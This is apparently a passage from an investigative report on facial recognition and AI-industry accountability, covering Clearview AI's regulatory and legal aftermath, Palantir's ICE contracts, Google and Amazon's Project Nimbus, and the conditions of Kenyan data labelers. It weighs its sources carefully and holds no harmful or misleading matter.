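The clearest effects came when agencies acted on reporters' questions, which drew on the leaked log. Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition in November 2020 after the team asked about nearly 475 searches, which a deputy chief said were "not authorized." Washington state's National Guard removed Clearview from an officer training course after a similar inquiry. In Finland, the reporters' questions prompted the bureau to notify the data protection ombudsman of a possible breach.

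The reporting also led to a dispute with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO had begun studying facial recognition in August 2019, before Clearview was publicly known. It surveyed 42 agencies, and ten said they had used Clearview between April 2018 and March 2020. Five others in the leaked log reported no use: the Capitol Police, the federal probation service, the Pentagon's protection force, the Transportation Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*, the Pentagon force and the tax investigators had already conceded that some employees might have tried it.

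GAO replied that agencies had reported their own use and had several chances to correct their answers. But GAO also found that 13 of 14 agencies couldn't track which outside systems their employees used. One had denied using any, then polled its staff and found more than 1,000 searches. The agencies' denials in the survey are therefore weak evidence against the log. The case is strongest for the two agencies that had made concessions. For the other three, the log is most of the evidence.

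The link between the reporting and foreign regulators' actions is less direct. The UK and Australian privacy commissioners opened a joint inquiry in July 2020, after the team reported searches in both countries, and Australia later ordered Clearview to delete its citizens' data. Canadian commissioners began investigating after the Toronto Star, working with BuzzFeed News, reported on use there, and in 2021 they found that Clearview had broken privacy law. BuzzFeed News itself drew these connections, and the Times's revelations had already brought Clearview to regulators' attention.

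Other European cases had separate origins. Hamburg's regulator acted on one person's complaint. Meyer (2021) reported in *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI’s facial recognition service* that a coalition of digital rights groups had filed complaints in several countries in May 2021. France ordered Clearview to delete its data later that year. The French regulator had earlier told the team that it was investigating several complaints.

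The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in May 2020 under an Illinois law that restricts companies' collection of biometric data. Ton-That argued that Clearview, like a search engine, used only public information, and that the First Amendment protected its work. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide, and to keep it from Illinois state and local agencies for five years. It also agreed to stop giving officers free trials without their employers' approval. The team's April 2021 study had documented such trials, but the lawsuit preceded the study, and nothing shows that the study led to this term.

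### Clearview in 2026

Clearview remains in business, and its database now holds about 60 billion faces, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"). Vlačihová judges that European enforcement against the company is going badly. ICE is still a customer. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency serving Native American tribes, had Clearview in operation months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases, according to Kimery's (2026) *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

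Clearview AI continues to advertise successes, announcing in *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) that an operation with a child protection group had located 34 missing children and teenagers. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the company is also developing a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on someone's online identity, background and associates. A false positive would then attach all of this information to the wrong person.

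In July 2026, a US appeals court threw out a class-action settlement, separate from the ACLU's, that would have given people in Clearview's database a share of the company's value instead of a fixed sum. The judges objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A first tribunal overturned the fine, but a higher one ruled mainly for the regulator in October 2025 and later let Clearview appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argues that it doesn't monitor anyone's behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI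 spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The campaign group Privacy International replies that serving foreign police doesn't exempt the company from UK data protection law (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026).

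## Contracts and insiders at Palantir and other AI companies

After leaving Business Insider, Haskins reported on AI companies that sell to federal agencies and armed forces. In May 2024 she covered the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a new conference in Washington, for The Guardian. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, hosted the event, and Palantir was the lead sponsor. Slashdot's *Palantir's First-Ever AI Warfare Conference* reproduces her opening, which describes attendees as America's "most outspoken justifiers of war crimes." She conceded that the people there would not describe the event that way. Her moral judgment here is harsher than most of what she had written about Ring.

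Haskins returned for WIRED in June 2025 and watched software demonstrations at Palantir's booth. When she stepped away and came back, Eliano Younes, the company's head of strategic engagement, told her that WIRED was not allowed there and that he would call the police if it tried to return. Techdirt's *Palantir Continues To Burnish Its Evil Tech Overlord Reputation* identifies Haskins as the reporter. Her own article, as quoted by Roush (2025) in *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration*, mentions only "a WIRED journalist." Later that day, Palantir had security remove at least three other journalists from the conference, which was free and open to the press.

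Haskins's account of her own quarrel has some outside support. Poulson wrote in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions* that Palantir staff had intimidated her. He was one of the three journalists removed, so he had a grievance too, but Younes defended his own conduct online. According to Techdirt's unfriendly summary, Younes objected to the journalists' coverage and to one reporter's past rudeness. The organizers instead cited their rule against filming without permission. That could explain Poulson's removal better than the threat to Haskins, since he had been filming and she was watching a demonstration.

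Poulson had been filming security remove Jessica Le Masurier of France 24. She had been questioning Palantir about a $30 million contract with ICE.

### The ImmigrationOS contract

ICE has been a Palantir customer for more than a decade, under the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). In 2014 it ordered a $41 million system called Investigative Case Management, which holds personal and criminal records. ICE announced in 2021 that it would replace Palantir's technology with its own, but the replacement failed and ICE reversed the decision a year later. In April 2025, ICE added new deportation software to Palantir's existing order, citing urgency as its reason for not inviting other bids.

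The new software was the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. In a notice titled ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the agency asked for a prototype before 25 September 2025, with three functions:

- selecting people for arrest and organizing the arrests, "especially" members of transnational criminal organizations, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas
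- tracking people who leave the country on their own, with "near real-time visibility"
- managing cases from identification to removal, so that deportations take less time and money

The word "especially" gives those groups priority but doesn't limit the system to them. One of the groups, people who have overstayed visas, is very different from violent criminals, since overstaying is ordinarily a civil violation. The only function that ICE labeled as tracking concerns people who leave voluntarily. The notice doesn't explain how ICE would learn that someone had left, or which databases the software would search.

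ICE's request doesn't show whether Palantir delivered a working system or whether officers used it, but in September 2025 the agency awarded the company another $29.9 million to continue supporting ImmigrationOS, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*. By April 2026 ICE had committed about $151 million under the older case management order, which also covers maintenance, and $86 million under an order to modernize case management for its deportation branch. Some of these amounts may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

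The best evidence of use came from other reporters. In April 2025 the technology site 404 Media obtained internal Palantir messages and a wiki page, which revealed a six-month project to help ICE find people it had flagged for deportation. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* published the whole wiki page. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described a Palantir tool that maps potential targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE was using it to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

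That story combined internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. Some of the addresses came from the Department of Health and Human Services. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) reported criticism of the connection when many people were already condemning ICE officers' conduct in Minneapolis. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy, a user guide that 404 Media published later that month indicated that officers might need to turn off the tool's normal safeguards during "special operations" against predefined groups.

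In court filings unsealed by October 2026, people suing the government in Maine allege that federal agents compiled dossiers on observers of ICE operations and stored them in the older case management system. The allegation is unproven. Asked in Congress in March about a database of protesters, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said "we're not creating a database," according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026). Even if the allegation is true, her answer could have been literally accurate, because agents would have been adding people to an existing database.

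### Palantir's defense and its former employees

Palantir usually defends itself by saying that it sells software, while its customers own the data and control how they use it. This is partly right, since ICE sets its own enforcement priorities and decides whom to detain. But in its notice, ICE requested configuration, engineering and hosting as well as software licenses. A company that designs a map of potential targets for its customer makes some uses of the customer's data much easier, even if it owns none of that data.

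The company's own history also weakens the defense. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said for years that Palantir supported progressive values and that he had walked away from contracts he considered unethical, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). By December 2025 he was defending the president's immigration policies. In February 2026, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller and a trustee of pension funds that own Palantir shares, asked Palantir's board for an independent human rights assessment. He wrote that in 2020 the company had declined certain contracts because they risked "disproportionate immigration enforcement." A company that turns down work for that reason has accepted some responsibility for what its customers do.

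The investor Paul Graham wanted to know whether Palantir would refuse an improper government request. He told NPR he was frustrated with the company's response and that the country might need people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with helping to avert a nuclear war. Palantir declined to comment, according to NPR's *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025).

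In May 2025 a group of former employees published an open letter warning about the Trump administration's use of AI and other technology, including in deportations. Allyn (2025) reported that they hoped to start a "domino effect" of resistance among tech workers. They wrote, in conditional terms, that injustices "could be facilitated by the very software infrastructure we help build." Former engineers are well placed to judge what the software makes possible, but they may not know how ICE uses it now.

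The signatories were also self-selected, and people who are content with their former employer rarely organize open letters, so the letter is poor evidence of what most Palantir staff think. Critics are more accountable when they give their names, as another former employee, Juan Sebastián Pinto, did when he criticized the company's government work in an interview with NPR. Fortune (2026) quoted an unnamed former employee who said that staff were supposed to prevent abuses but "we seem to be enabling them." Readers can't tell what that person worked on or when they left.

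Confidentiality agreements can make this problem worse. A former employee bound by one may feel free to condemn a contract in general terms but not to describe a meeting, a feature or a customer's request. This makes vague criticism hard to interpret, because the critic may know little or may be withholding the most useful details. Leaked documents such as the wiki page can supply some of those details, but an internal justification of a project also reflects what managers wanted staff to believe.

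### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Israel signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion joint contract with Google and Amazon to move government ministries' information systems onto the companies' cloud servers. According to Opinio Juris' *Upstream Harms* (2026), Haskins reported in 2024 that the Israel Defense Forces had been central to the project from the start, had shaped its design and were using it operationally.

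A Google spokesperson said the Nimbus contract was not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to KQED. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed out that the request for proposals had come from Israel's finance ministry. But when Israel announced Nimbus, the ministry said the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment, and others."

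The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that Israel's defense ministry and the IDF were both Nimbus customers. It also cited a 63-page Israeli government document requiring two state-owned arms makers to use the service. In March 2024, Google signed a Nimbus-based consulting deal with the ministry, according to EFF, a digital rights group that has campaigned on the Nimbus contract.

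These facts show that Nimbus is not purely civilian. They don't directly contradict the spokesperson's narrower statement, because an army can keep payrolls, medical files and supply records on the same rented servers as a list of targets. A contract shows only that the army may use the service. EFF notes that the Israeli military has publicly credited Nimbus with helping it conduct the war, which implies wartime use, but "helping" could mean anything from running a logistics system to choosing what to bomb. To connect the service with a particular strike, a reporter would need system logs, a document that names the service, or an account from someone who took part.

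The Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call came closest. They obtained a recording of a July 2024 speech by Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that processes data for the whole Israeli army. She confirmed that the army was using civilian technology companies' cloud storage and AI services in Gaza, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* (2024). According to Responsible Statecraft, military sources also told the reporters that information in Amazon's cloud had, on rare occasions, helped confirm airstrikes intended to assassinate people. This is evidence of a specific use, although it comes from unnamed sources. It concerns Amazon's servers, so it doesn't show that Google's statement about its own work was false.

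In *Leaked documents reveal Google’s alleged awareness of human rights risks*, Biddle (2025) reported on later leaks showing that Google had worried it couldn't control how Israel would use Nimbus. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, said it sounded as if Google was giving the Israeli military "a blank check," according to the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*. Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about what it could see or control.

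In October 2025 The Guardian reported on leaked terms of the 2021 deal, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has summarized. The terms bar Google and Amazon from restricting how Israeli government agencies, security services and military units use their cloud products. The companies also agreed to alert Israel with signals hidden in payments if they gave its data to foreign courts or investigators. Both companies denied evading any legal obligations.

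That denial doesn't address military use. If Google can't restrict what a military unit does with the service, its statement about sensitive workloads describes what Google expected or intended, which it has little power to enforce. The terms also fit Haskins's finding that the IDF was involved from the start, since the original deal protected military users, but they don't show what any unit did with its access. EFF wrote to both companies asking for more transparency. In April 2026 it complained that Amazon had never replied and that Google had repeatedly promised answers without taking meaningful action.

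### The workers who label data

AI companies rely on workers abroad, such as Ring's moderators in Ukraine. Data labelers mark up images, text and other material so models can learn from it, and content moderators review posts that may break a platform's rules.

On 22 May 2024, 97 data labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote to President Biden before his meeting with Kenya's president, William Ruto. In Foxglove's *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024), they said they worked through outsourcing firms for companies including Facebook, Scale AI and OpenAI. They accused American technology companies of undermining Kenyan labor law and said their working conditions "amount to modern day slavery," Quartz reported. They wanted the two governments to address those conditions in trade negotiations.

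In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan advocate for data labelers, described people working for a full month without being paid and having nobody to report it to. She also said that discussions of platform work usually focused on drivers and delivery workers and left out data labelers.

Workers know their own pay and hours first-hand, so they are stronger witnesses on those subjects than Palantir's former employees are on ICE's current operations. But the 97 people who signed the letter are not a random sample of Kenya's data workers, so the letter can't show how common unpaid wages are. Payslips would help establish that. Contracts between the technology companies and their suppliers would help show who was responsible, because a low price or a tight deadline set in California can limit what an employer in Nairobi pays.

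Sama, an outsourcing company that labels AI data in East Africa, says its business supports an ethical supply chain and brings jobs to people who need them. Researchers visited three of its centers in Kenya and Uganda and interviewed workers, who described low wages, insecure jobs and harassment. The researchers argued that competition pushes even a company with a social mission to limit what it does for its workers.
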